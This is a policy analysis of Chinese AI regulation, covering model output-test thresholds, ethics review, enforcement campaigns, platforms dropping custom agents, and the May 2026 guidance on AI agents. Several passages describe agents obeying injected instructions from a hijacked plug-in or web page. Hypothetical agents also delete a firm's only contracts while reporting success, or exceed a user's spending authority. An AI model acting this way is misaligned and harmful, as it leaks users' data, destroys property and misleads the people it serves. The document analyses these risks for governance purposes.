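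The model fails the whole output test because the standard requires every result to meet its threshold, and the model refuses too many legitimate questions. The developer has to make it answer at least six more of them, on subjects where a badly worded answer could count against it in the other checks.

Because the thresholds are averages, a model could meet them while failing every sampled question on one topic, though no Chinese regulator would knowingly accept such a model. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains only the minimum of 50 about inciting separatism. A draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and a model that gets all 25 wrong and everything else right scores 97.5 percent. It would probably pass the refusal test too. If 20 of the 500 improper requests concern separatism, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them, and a model that complies with all 12 and refuses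 the rest still has a refusal rate of 96 percent.

The 90 percent floor is in the body of the standard, but the sample sizes and refusal thresholds are in an appendix "for reference", so a regulator could test more heavily. However, CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. The standard requires the company to assess the model again in-house after an important update, but does not specify which updates are important.

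### Ethics review

Filing concerns services for the public, while ethics review applies to research and development and so can cover a model that a company never intends to release. MIIT and nine other departments adopted the review measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and published them at the start of April. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the measures cover AI work that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

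Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work are responsible for reviewing it, and Article 9 requires them to set up an ethics committee. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", as aisafetychina points out, but the final text dropped those words. The duty may still be limited, because Article 9 refers back to Article 4 of the general rules on science ethics, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which requires AI organisations to have a committee only if their research touches ethically sensitive fields.

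The project leader submits a plan that describes the algorithms, data sources, test methods and expected users, along with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed commitment to research ethics. At least five committee members must attend a full review. They consider the project's benefits, fairness, transparency and privacy protection, whether its records make decisions traceable, and whether people can control it. On control, Article 15 requires them to check whether users can guide the system and intervene in its basic operation. The committee has 30 days, which it can extend in complex cases, to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it. It reviews approved projects again, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

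An organisation without a suitable committee can pay a **service centre** to do the review. Local authorities or ministries set up these centres at existing institutions and supervise them. A centre may not do both the initial review and the expert re-review of the same project. How well the system works will depend on how many competent centres exist. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May MIIT began a pilot programme in the provincial-level regions that have national AI pilot zones. aisafetychina reports that CAICT was considering its own centre and planned supporting standards with another institute.

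Some projects need **expert re-review** after the committee has approved them. Provincial authorities or ministries organise a group of outside experts, who have another 30 days to give their opinion. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of that opinion and must follow up at least every six months. The list of such projects has three entries:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
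- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

The last entry matters most for agents, and it depends on both how autonomous a system is and where it is used. An agent that adjusts a patient's insulin dose or controls valves in a chemical plant would seem to qualify. The flight-booking agent would not, even if nobody supervised it, because booking the wrong ticket doesn't endanger anyone's health. The measures don't define "highly autonomous", so a developer could argue that a system isn't highly autonomous if it asks a nurse to confirm each dose.

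Under Article 26, a project may be exempt from expert re-review if it already goes through filing or approval under the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and that procedure includes ethical requirements. For a public chatbot, this avoids two official examinations of the same thing. How the exception applies to a medical agent built on a filed model is less clear, since officials may not have examined the agent's effects on patients when the model was filed.

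Like the generative AI rule, the measures set no fines of their own and rely on the penalties in other legislation (Article 32).

### Why these procedures fit agents badly

None of the 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025 is an unauthorised or mistaken action. Suppose an employee asks an office agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent deletes a folder it decides is no longer in use and reports that it has recovered 40 gigabytes. If the folder held the only copies of the firm's contracts, the deletion would harm the firm, but every sentence the agent wrote could still pass the standard's test.

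The standard has a few provisions that help govern agents. Providers must monitor inputs for injection attacks, in which hidden instructions take over a model, and must have safeguards that match the risk when a service is used for automatic control or financial information. But under the reference method, an assessor verifies those safeguards by checking whether the company's technical plans include them, and no one has to give the agent a task and observe what it does.

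Testing single answers also reveals little about how an agent will handle long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time. Steps that are acceptable on their own can also cause harm in sequence. An agent may be allowed to read a customer file and to send email, but if it reads the file and then emails it to a stranger, it has leaked personal data.

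An agent's tools and permissions can change while its model stays the same. The standard requires a new assessment after important model updates, but if the firm later connects its office agent to the payroll system, that doesn't count as one. If the agent is a registered application, the CAC's notice requires its provider to display which model it uses, but not which accounts it can open or what it can delete. The new connection may also introduce security weaknesses. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), some frameworks for building agents accept local requests by default without checking who sent them, so attackers can exploit the agent's tools to gain wider access.

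The public-opinion trigger is also a poor match for agents, because it depends on a service's influence over what people say and do together, while an agent's capacity for harm depends largely on its permissions. An agent that pays household bills may have no effect on public opinion but still empty a bank account. Most such agents will probably enter the registers anyway, because they run on general-purpose models that clearly meet the trigger, but their registration will be based on tests of content.

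Chinese specialists have recognised much of this. CAICT describes filing, security assessment and enforcement campaigns as the core of China's system, but it considers current means of testing AI risks seriously inadequate and doubts that fixed standards can constrain models whose abilities keep changing. According to aisafetychina's summary, a TC260 report on agents identifies 11 threats and groups them by perception, planning, memory and action. This scheme is very different from the 31 types of harmful content. The report also proposes new standards for agents, including one for testing them. The Agent Opinions provide for filing and product recalls in sensitive sectors.

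Ethics review comes closest among the existing procedures to what governing an agent requires, because the committee must consider human control and keep checking after approval, and the project leader must report new risks to it. But the review is tied to a research project. A customer who connects a finished agent to a new tool may have no research project to submit, and the developer may not know about the connection.

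## What the enforcement record shows

Once a product is on the market, the CAC enforces the AI rules mostly through clean-up campaigns. It names a set of problems, local offices spend a few months pressing the platforms in their area to remove offending material, and the CAC then publishes totals. Regulators also publish individual cases, often with the company's name partly hidden. None of the AI cases below includes the amount of a fine.

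On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rule took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The store told the developers that they lacked the permits China required for deep synthesis services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) by Han Kun Law Offices. In the first half of 2024, the CAC and local authorities punished several website operators for selling access to ChatGPT, according to Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*, where "agents" means resellers rather than software.

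### The campaigns and their totals

In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against AI misuse. China Daily (2025) describes two phases, one aimed at illegal AI applications and missing labels, the other at people who used AI for impersonation, rumours and pornography. By 20 June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 products, removed over 960,000 items of content and shut down more than 3,700 accounts, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

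The CAC counted agents among those products, together with web applications and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). It gave no national figure for agents alone, but Shanghai's office reported that platforms there had taken down about 2,700 agents, according to TechNode (2025). The office's targets included one-click tools that undress people in photographs, unauthorised face and voice cloning, and unregistered AI services.

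TechNode (2026) reports that further action on unlabelled AI content in early 2026 led to penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, including invented stories and impersonations of public figures.

The CAC announced a larger, four-month campaign on 30 April 2026. Its targets included "digital swill", or low-grade AI content with muddled logic and harmful values, and large models that had not completed registration, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The first phase dealt mainly with AI services: missing filings, weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning, which is planting material to distort a model's answers. The second phase dealt with what people made with those services.

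The 2026 figures in the table come from two CAC statements carried by 新华网, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), and from Shanghai's announcement, carried in ITBear's *上海出手了，1.4万个违规智能体被下架* (2026).

| Reported | Area | AI products dealt with | Items removed or blocked | Accounts dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Shanghai | About 2,700 agents | 820,000+ | 1,400+ |
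| 20 June 2025 | National | 3,500+ products, including agents | 960,000+ | 3,700+ |
| 26 June 2026 | Shanghai, phase one | 14,000+ agents | 4.87 million+ | 18,000+ |
| 6 July 2026 | National, phase one | 14,000+ products, including agents | 6 million+ | 26,000+ |
| 2 September 2026 | National, phase two | 2,400+ websites, apps and similar | 5.61 million+ | 49,000+ |

For phase one, the CAC counted a little over 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products nationwide, but ten days earlier Shanghai alone had reported more than 14,000 agents. Both figures are rounded, but if the two offices counted in the same way, nearly every product in the national total was an agent on a platform that Shanghai supervises. Shanghai also accounts for about four fifths of the content removed, and the 2025 figures are similarly lopsided.

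Seventeen platforms, which Shanghai's office had called to a meeting on 13 May, removed the 14,000 products. MiniMax, for example, took down agents that offered to undress people in photographs or helped with gambling. On consumer platforms, *zhinengti* often means a chatbot to which a user has given a name, a character and some instructions. Many such chatbots would have only some of the five abilities in the Agent Opinions' definition. A platform can delete thousands of them without closing an app, so the 14,000 figure is not a count of companies or apps.

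The CAC published seven types of case from phase two, and only one mentions agents by name: agents on several platforms had obscene cover pictures, introductions or conversations. Another type involved "AI hosting" software, which runs social media accounts and posts comments as if a person were behind them. This is the closest either phase came to punishing something a system did by itself. But the accounts in the published examples were promoting the software, and the CAC treated this as a problem of fake commenters.

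For most of the examples, the CAC reported that accounts had been dealt with "according to law and agreement". The agreement is the platform's contract with its users. An unknown share of the 49,000 accounts may therefore have lost access because a platform applied its own terms of service, without any official penalty.

### Orders, removals and penalties against individual services

The first formal step is often a summons, in which officials call in a company's managers, explain what is wrong and set a deadline. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that on 25 November 2025 the CAC announced it had summoned the companies behind a batch of apps that broke the labelling measures, and had ordered some of the apps off the market. Some apps put no visible label on AI content or dropped the label when a user exported a file. Others published users' uploads without checking them for hidden labels.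 On 14 November the CAC had reported action against more than 11,000 accounts that impersonated public figures, as part of a campaign against using AI imitations to sell goods in live streams and short videos.

The same month, Shanghai's office had local app stores remove 54 apps that used generative AI in breach of the rules, and it rechecked 26 websites that it had earlier told to take down AI functions. It also penalised three websites that refused to correct their problems. These were its first penalties under the generative AI rule, which was by then more than two years old. Five other websites had skipped the security assessment or offered to ghost-write academic papers. Because these were first offences, the office did not penalise them, but it made them remove the functions and gave them guidance on filing.

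Chongqing regulators penalised an AI platform in Rongchang district in December 2025. The operator had not set up the required security and content-moderation systems, and the platform's chat function produced prohibited material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). The city's regulators also penalised four providers under both the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*.

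The most detailed official list is the CAC's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), published on 15 September. Two of its ten cases concern AI services:

- A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program for AI chat and image generation. It added no visible labels, left the required details out of the files' metadata and had not met the security assessment requirements. Regulators cited the deep synthesis rule, the labelling measures and the 2018 regulation on security assessments, and ordered the mini-program offline.
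- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed users' questions to several other companies' models. It had not carried out a security assessment. Regulators cited the generative AI rule and the 2018 regulation, issued a warning, ordered corrections and required strict treatment of the people responsible.

The CAC reported no fine in either case. Six of the other eight cases, all about cybersecurity or personal data, ended in fines. In Anhui, for instance, a company left test data on a badly secured system and lost more than 2,400 internal documents. A property company in Chongqing had collected over 5,000 customers' facial records without their separate consent. The CAC picked these ten cases for publicity, so they are a poor sample, but the difference is consistent with the law, since neither the deep synthesis rule nor the generative AI rule sets a fine of its own.

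Criminal cases are even rarer. In the September list, the CAC referred one person to the police, an employee who had planted malicious code in an app with about 350,000 users after a dispute over his contract. This was ordinary sabotage and did not involve a malfunctioning AI system. According to Bird & Bird, Shanghai's 2025 list of cases about companies' reputations also classed AI-generated rumours, together with extortion, as illegal and criminal acts.

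In May 2025 the National Cybersecurity Information Center also named 35 apps for collecting personal data beyond what users had authorised or the service needed, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). The two chatbots in the title come from well-known AI companies.

Newspapers sometimes find problems before regulators act. In April and May 2026, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested several AI companion apps and found sexualised characters and a youth mode that a child could skip with one tap. On 28 May, a district cyberspace office in Hangzhou told the paper that it had pushed one of the apps, EchoMe, to leave the market and correct its faults. The app had not returned by 21 July (冯, 2026, *拟人化互动服务之变*). MoMood, another companion app, suspended its service from 21 May to make changes. The rule on human-like interactive services took effect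 only on 15 July, so it can't have been the legal basis for either step.

### How the big platforms dropped custom agents

In the weeks before 15 July, three of China's largest AI apps withdrew features that let people use or create custom agents. Tencent was first, removing the feature from Yuanbao on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao's users that its agents would go offline on 15 July. The next morning, Alibaba told Qwen's users that human-like and user-created agents would go offline on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. These details come from *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) and 冯's report, which gives the date of Tencent's removal.

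*告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026) reports that on the afternoon of 15 July a reporter could still chat with Doubao's recommended agents but could no longer create one, and that by evening the whole tab had gone. The agents included assistants, tutors, role-playing characters and companions, each with its own way of speaking. Users had until 15 October to look at their old conversations. By 15 July, a consumer complaints platform held 344 complaints about agents. One person who claimed to be a minor had paid to unlock a companion on another app, and the company then restricted the character during its "compliance adjustment".

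The human-like rule did not require any of this. A custom agent that only corrected essays would have fallen outside it, and a companion for adults could lawfully have stayed if the company met the rule's conditions. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute for the electronics and information industry, argued in 新华网's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that the rule had set safety limits for custom agents without holding them back.

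The companies chose to close the features, but the rule gave them good reason to. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Feng that platforms feared mixed use. A user might create an English tutor, for example, and begin to confide in it every night. If the tutor remembers the conversations and answers with sympathy, it may have become a companion covered by the rule. Platforms can't easily inspect every user-made agent because there are so many, so Zhang thought they had closed the features to be safe.

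Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, pointed to the thresholds for safety assessments, which popular apps such as Doubao and Qwen easily exceed. He thought the platforms would have faced almost unlimited responsibility for reviewing what users had made. According to *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributed the withdrawals to compliance costs and uncertainty about risk, and doubted that people would agree on where emotional interaction begins.

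The shutdowns may also have a commercial explanation. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), the internet analyst Liu Dingding says the companies might be cutting investment in a business with limited prospects as well as avoiding misuse by third parties. In late June, Doubao had introduced paid functions aimed at office work and other complex tasks. 宋 and 温 describe a wider shift of resources in that direction.

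Doubao gave its users only one reason, "product function adjustments", so nobody outside the company can say how much each motive mattered. The timing makes it very likely that the rule contributed, but the rule alone doesn't explain why the platforms removed so much. A company that expected to make good money from custom agents could have kept the tutors and assistants, paid for better screening and sought approval for the companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded one human-like interaction service among the 133 that completed model filing in September and October, so at least one company did take the official route. Once the rule had made the features expensive to keep, weak profits probably made full withdrawal an easy decision.

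### How much the record can prove

The campaign totals measure what regulators and platforms did, but they can't show how many services obey the rules because the CAC doesn't publish how many it checked or how many passed. Shanghai's count of removed agents rose about fivefold between 2025 and 2026. This could mean that violations became more common, that platforms searched harder, or that users had created many more agents. If a platform had 100,000 agents one year and 500,000 the next, and removed 2.7 percent each time, its removals would rise from 2,700 to 13,500 with no change in compliance.

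Testing a sample of services and publishing the results would give a better measure. Shanghai had three specialist organisations test 32 popular AI products in 2026, and its staff inspected four companies on site. The city announced that it had told companies to fix poor labelling and weak content review, but it gave no pass rate.

Southern Metropolis Daily's tests are small, but they are better evidence of compliance. When the newspaper went back to a companion app called 喵呜小手机 after 15 July, it found that the app had added identity checks but still offered many sexualised characters, including some presented as 16-year-old girls. This is only one app, but it shows that a service could openly break the rule in the week it took effect, after nearly three months of a national campaign.

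The totals also depend on what the authorities look for. A platform can search millions of posts for obscene pictures or missing labels, and the public can report them. If an agent pays the wrong bill or forwards a private document, usually only the user and the company will know. The shortage of such cases in the public record is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

Informal pressure is even harder to trace. Before the human-like rule took effect, Shanghai's office briefed nearly 100 platforms on it and urged them to verify minors' ages and prevent emotional dependence. Zhejiang's office gave major platforms compliance advice tailored to each company, and Guangdong's office pressed operators individually to correct particular apps. The public sees a total or a sentence in a press release and rarely learns what officials asked of a particular company. The public record would look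 the same whether ByteDance dropped its custom agents on an official's advice or on its own.

None of these published penalties was for something an agent did autonomously, such as making a payment its user had not approved, deleting files or using an account without permission. Where the authorities gave reasons for removing agents, they cited what the agents displayed or said, or what their creators had built them to offer. Regulators faulted the Sichuan and Jiangsu companies for missing labels and assessments, and did not need to show that either service had harmed anyone.

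The law helps explain the gap, because the four AI rules contain no clear basis for punishing a company over its agent's unauthorised payment. A regulator would probably have to treat the matter as a failure of cybersecurity, data protection or consumer protection. Such a case could already be on file under one of those headings, with no mention of an agent.

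## What the May 2026 guidance on agents says and what it inherits

The Agent Opinions are China's first national text to cover agents' actions as well as what they tell people. They consist of a statement of principles, 38 numbered items and a short closing part on implementation. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, ten items deal with security and governance, 19 describe uses for officials to promote, and nine concern technology, standards and industry growth. Most items set a task without specifying who must carry it out or by when.

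### Three classes of decision

Item 6 departs furthest from the older rules. It calls for clear boundaries, and clear permissions, for three classes of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that need the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may make on its own

Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, so they can overrule the agent even on decisions in the third class. The agent must also stay within the authority its user has given it.

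The four departmental rules contain nothing like this. The nearest equivalent is the right to switch off personalised recommendations, which affects what a person sees but not what a system does on their behalf. Geopolitechs compares item 6 with European discussions of "meaningful human control" and lists the product questions it raises, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans. The three agencies created the classes without assigning any decisions to them, which leaves these questions unanswered.

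### A trip to Chengdu

Suppose a traveller in Beijing asks an AI travel agent to get her to Chengdu on Friday evening and find her a hotel, for up to 1,500 yuan. The agent searches, books, pays and, if plans change, cancels. The table gives a plausible class for each step.

| Step | Plausible class | What the text leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for flights and hotels | Left to the agent | Whether she has a right to know which sellers it ignored |
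| Books a seat and a room | Needs authorisation | Whether her first instruction is enough, or she must approve the particular flight |
| Pays with a stored card | Needs authorisation, or reserved to her above some amount | What the amount is, and whether it applies to each payment or the whole trip |
| Cancels a booking | Needs authorisation, or reserved to her if she would lose money | Whether permission to book includes permission to cancel |

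Suppose the agent pays 980 yuan for a flight and 420 for a hotel room, 1,400 in all. On Friday afternoon the airline postpones the flight to Saturday, so the agent buys a seat with another airline for 1,260 yuan and requests a refund for the first ticket. The traveller has now been charged 2,660 yuan, though no single payment exceeded 1,500. The agent stayed within her limit if it applied to each payment, but exceeded its authority if the limit applied to the whole trip. She might still have thanked a human assistant for doing the same thing.

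Her right to know is just as vague. The agent could ask before it buys the second ticket, message her afterwards, or record the purchase in a history she can open. If the airline doesn't give refunds, only asking first protects her final say. A regulator could require advance approval for anything the user can't undo, but the agencies don't mention reversibility.

Item 6 also doesn't specify who sets the boundaries. Regulators could set them in a rule, TC260 in a standard, the company in its default settings, or the traveller herself. Until an authority acts, the company will mostly decide, because it designs the settings and writes the user agreement. Item 13 reinforces this by encouraging platforms and providers to define each side's rights and responsibilities in fair agreements. A company that earns a commission on every booking has a reason to let its agent book freely.

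Blanket consent is the hardest case. The setup screen might have a single box that says "I allow the assistant to book, pay and cancel on my behalf." Ticking it probably isn't enough to authorise every decision, though it might cover most of what a travel agent does. One could argue that it covers everything, because the agent has to stay within the user's authorisation and this user has authorised everything. But reserving a class of decisions to the user implies that she can't hand over some decisions, and that class would be empty if one tick could cover them all.

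Asking for approval at every step wouldn't solve the problem either, because a user who has to confirm twelve steps to book one trip will soon confirm them without reading, and will then have the final say in name only.

### Controls on behaviour and on the supply chain

Limits on an agent's authority do little unless something enforces them. Item 7 calls for embedded rules and "behavioral guardrails", and item 2 for tools to detect an agent's improper behaviour, block it and help recover from it. For the travel agent, a guardrail could be a simple program between the model and the bank that rejects any payment over the traveller's limit. It would work even if the model had misinterpreted her request or been manipulated by a malicious web page. Item 10 adds joint review by people and machines.

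The agencies also want verifiable, traceable records of agents' behaviour. A good record of the Chengdu trip would contain the traveller's instruction, the offers the agent found, its choice and every payment. If she had asked for a refundable fare, she could prove it. Item 7 suggests blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter afterwards. Blockchain would help reveal later tampering, but it wouldn't correct an entry that was false from the start. The provision only calls for exploring such records in "key application scenarios", and it sets neither minimum contents nor a retention period.

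Item 9 concerns the supply chain. The travel agent might run on one company's model, reach airlines through another company's interface and convert currencies with a third company's plug-in. An attacker who takes over the plug-in could use it to give the model hidden instructions to send out the traveller's passport number. The agencies call for security standards that cover an agent's whole life cycle and for tighter management of model access, interface calls and extension tools. They also propose sharing information about security weaknesses and publishing alerts.

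According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, security research on open-source agent frameworks has found risks of credential theft, leaks of company data, and injected instructions that make agents act without authorisation. The deep synthesis rule already gave duties to "technical supporters" in order to control synthetic content, but Item 9 also covers components whose output no user reads.

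In July, TC260's secretariat published a practice guide on deploying and using agents safely. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner drew on it for a checklist the following month. The commissioner's office (私隱專員公署, 2026) advises users to get installation files from official channels, check that they are authentic and complete, and avoid agents with clearly unreasonable security risks.

### Strict and light tiers

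Item 11 sets out tiered governance based on where people use an agent and how much effect it could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators decide which uses to permit, and they apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as "daily entertainment and office work", the agencies rely on compliance self-assessment, information reporting, platform governance and industry self-regulation. Item 14 adds voluntary credit ratings, which industry bodies could use to help discipline companies that hide defects or push people into spending.

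The agencies don't list the sensitive sectors. They may include healthcare, transport, media and public security, where item 3 supports mandatory standards. Geopolitechs also expects stricter treatment for finance, energy, government services and the courts, which is a reasonable guess, but item 11 doesn't name them. The travel agent could fall into either tier. Item 22 promotes agents for shopping, navigation and paying bills, which suggests light treatment, but this agent also spends money and deals with transport companies.

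Office work is a strange example of low risk. An office agent that deletes the only copies of a firm's contracts does serious damage without entering a sensitive sector, and one with access to payroll could do more. A regulator could still treat such an agent strictly, because potential impact is one of the two criteria. But the examples sort agents by field, while the harm often depends on what an agent can access and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

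None of the earlier AI rules provides for recalls, and the agencies don't explain how a recall would work for software. A car maker can repair or replace a recalled car. The maker of a faulty medical agent could switch it off, restore an earlier version or remove some of its permissions, but the treatment plans it had already produced would stay in patients' files. A sudden shutdown could also do harm if a hospital depended on the agent.

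The guidance also doesn't specify what a company must file or which test results it must achieve. Item 12 does propose third-party tests of agents' functions, performance, quality and compliance, with testing bodies recognising each other's results. These would be broader than the content tests for model filing, provided testers give the agents real tasks.

### The 19 application scenarios

The scenarios make up half of the numbered items:

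- **Science:** research exploration and help with research and development, including software engineering.
- **Industry:** manufacturing, energy and resources, transport, agriculture and financial risk control.
- **Consumption:** phones and other devices, culture and tourism, and commercial services.
- **Public welfare:** education, healthcare, human resources and information services.
- **Governance:** government services, the courts, public safety, cities, and tendering and bidding.

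In the English translation, every industrial item begins with "develop" and every governance item with "explore". The difference fits a principle in the Chinese text, which is to start with what is easy and proceed step by step. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, published the Chinese text beside an English version.

Many of these uses are in sectors that will probably face the strict tier. The same authorities are supposed to decide which of these uses to allow while also promoting agents that help diagnose illness, review evidence for courts and process administrative approvals. Item 28 also encourages platforms to use agents for content moderation and "public opinion guidance", so Chinese regulators see agents as a way to control content as well as a possible source of harmful content.

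### Legal force and the date of 15 July

The Agent Opinions list no violations, set no penalties and give no commencement date, which is to be expected of a policy opinion. Xinhua's English report calls them guidelines, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level opinions".

Some commentary nevertheless wrongly gives 15 July 2026 as the date on which the Agent Opinions became enforceable. The human-like rule took effect that day, as both Chen and Ma and Zhang reported at the time. The confusion probably arose because Doubao and Qwen shut down features called "agents" on the same date. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) notes that the human-like rule leaves out customer service bots and workplace assistants, two kinds of agent that the Agent Opinions promote.

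Guidance without penalties can still change what companies do. In the policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui says the guidance is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and major platform companies, which now have rules for pilots, testing and rollout. A state hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic agent has good reason to ask for test results and can make them a condition of the contract. The travel company faces less pressure because item 6 carries no penalty.

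### What had followed by December 2026

The three agencies promised supporting policies, but no departmental rule devoted to agents appears to have followed by early December 2026. The closest thing to an implementing rule is MIIT's 6 November notice on phones, tablets, wearables and other telecommunications devices with preinstalled agents. It covers permissions, task execution, security and users' rights, according to 周's report for Xinhua. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) gives more detail on the testing.

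During network access testing, device makers must verify that the agent and the device work properly together. They must also assess the risk of fraud. If a device changes significantly, the maker must report the change to MIIT and submit the device for testing as required. Online upgrades need a plan, an expert assessment and a consultation before users receive them.

This gives MIIT leverage because these devices need a network access licence. It also addresses a weakness of model filing, which barely covers an agent's tools and permissions. If a phone maker let its agent make payments, MIIT could treat that as a significant change and require new tests. But the notice covers devices with preinstalled agents, so it would probably not apply to an AI travel agent that runs on a website.

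MIIT also wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. Item 6 covers only the user and the agent, but the traveller's permission is of little use if the airline doesn't let agents operate its app.

Most of the other follow-up is voluntary. From 29 July to 12 August, TC260 consulted on a guide to security when agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*. The third Safety Framework followed in September at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

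Industry groups have acted on the call for self-regulation. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports on an agreement about personal information that the China Internet Association released in July. The Wuzhen convention of November is broader and is partly a plan for growth. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its commitments, which include spreading agents through traditional industries and widening access to them.

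A more general regulation could impose stronger obligations. On 3 July the CAC published a draft revision of the Measures on internet information services, a 2000 administrative regulation that ranks above the departmental rules. 央视新闻 reported that the draft would require all such services to get approval from the telecommunications authorities, and those that meet the public-opinion trigger to undergo a security assessment. It would also let regulators restrict serious offenders or ban them from the business. Wang Limei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, considers agents to be one form that internet information services now take. If the State Council adopts the revision and regulators share her view, many agents will need approval under a binding regulation, whatever happens to item 6.

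### What came from the earlier rules

The Agent Opinions don't name any of the four departmental rules. Their principles only call for a system that fits smoothly with existing policies and regulations, so the table compares the documents' contents. The labels "dropped" and "weakened" describe only the Agent Opinions, because the older rules still apply to every agent within their scope.

| Subject | Earlier rules | Agent Opinions | Result |
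|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | For services that meet the public-opinion trigger | For sensitive sectors and key industries (item 11) | Taken over, with a new trigger |
| Grading by risk | By number of users, interference with behaviour and other criteria | By use and potential impact (item 11) | Taken over and simplified |
| Testing | Security assessments and tests of content | Security, function, performance and compliance (items 8, 11 and 12) | Taken over and widened |
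| User choice | Opt-out from personalised recommendations | Final say over an agent's actions (item 6) | Taken over and widened |
| Platform duties | Review content, check labels, act against users | Fair platform rules and user agreements (item 13) | Taken over but weakened |
| Minors | Special modes, parental consent, no virtual partners | Guard against addiction and dependence (item 5) | Taken over but weakened |
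| Values and unfair treatment | Mainstream values, no unfair pricing | Mainstream values, no algorithmic exploitation (item 5) | Taken over |
| Decision authority | None | Three classes (item 6) | New |
| Recall | None, though regulators can order a service to stop | In sensitive sectors (item 11) | New |
| Agent identity | Identity checks on users only | Digital identities for agents (item 4) | New |
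| Supply chain | Duties for technical supporters | Models, interfaces and extension tools (item 9) | Mostly new |
| Training data | Lawful sources, consent, quality | A larger supply of good data (item 1) | Weakened |
| Labels on AI content | Visible and hidden labels | No mention | Dropped |
| Workers managed by algorithms | Protection of pay and rest | No mention | Dropped |
| Penalties | Warnings, suspensions and some fines | None | Dropped |

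The new trigger for filing may prove to be the most important change. A hospital's diagnostic agent has little influence on public opinion, but it works in a sector where a mistake can kill. Under item 11, its sector alone could be enough to require a filing. The change matters less for an agent that pays household bills, which may not count as part of a sensitive sector.

China's protections for minors predate its rules on companion apps. Han Kun Law Offices notes that the algorithm rule already requires a mode for minors with limits on content and time, as well as services adapted for older people. The CAC's December 2025 draft on human-like services would have covered any emotional interaction, but the final rule covers only continuous emotional interaction. aisafetychina describes the final text as softer in several respects, though stricter about children. Item 5 partly makes up for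 the narrower scope by applying the concern about dependence to all agents, including a shopping agent that befriends an elderly customer, but it contains nothing regulators can enforce.

The deep synthesis rule requires a provider to know who its users are. Item 4 would extend identity checks to agents, so that people and other systems could tell which agent they are dealing with and who developed it. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, compares these agent identities to identity cards.

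The omission of workers matters because item 17 promotes agents that schedule production and allocate resources. If an agent assigns deliveries to couriers, the algorithm rule still applies to the platform, but the agencies did not extend the rule's protection to factory employees whose shifts an agent plans.

### Earlier rules or industrial policy

These similarities suggest that the earlier AI rules shaped the Agent Opinions. Much of the evidence supports a rival explanation, that the document is an industrial policy to which officials added familiar safety language. The preamble names a single parent document, the AI Plus plan, and the Cyberspace Administration of China also cited that plan's 2027 adoption target when it explained the Agent Opinions. The State Council built the plan around science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation.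 The application scenarios in the Agent Opinions follow the first five in the same order, and the last numbered item covers the sixth.

Agents had also received state support before May. Cullen International's *The rise of AI agents in China* (April 2026) reports that central and local governments had already funded them. A related document from January, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, is plainly industrial policy and also emphasises agents. Its Chinese text opens with almost the same wording as the May guidance about carrying out the AI Plus plan.

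The list of issuing bodies doesn't help to decide between the explanations. The central cyberspace office co-issued the manufacturing document, so the CAC's name on the Agent Opinions doesn't make them a product of content regulation. The NDRC and MIIT had also both signed the generative AI rule.

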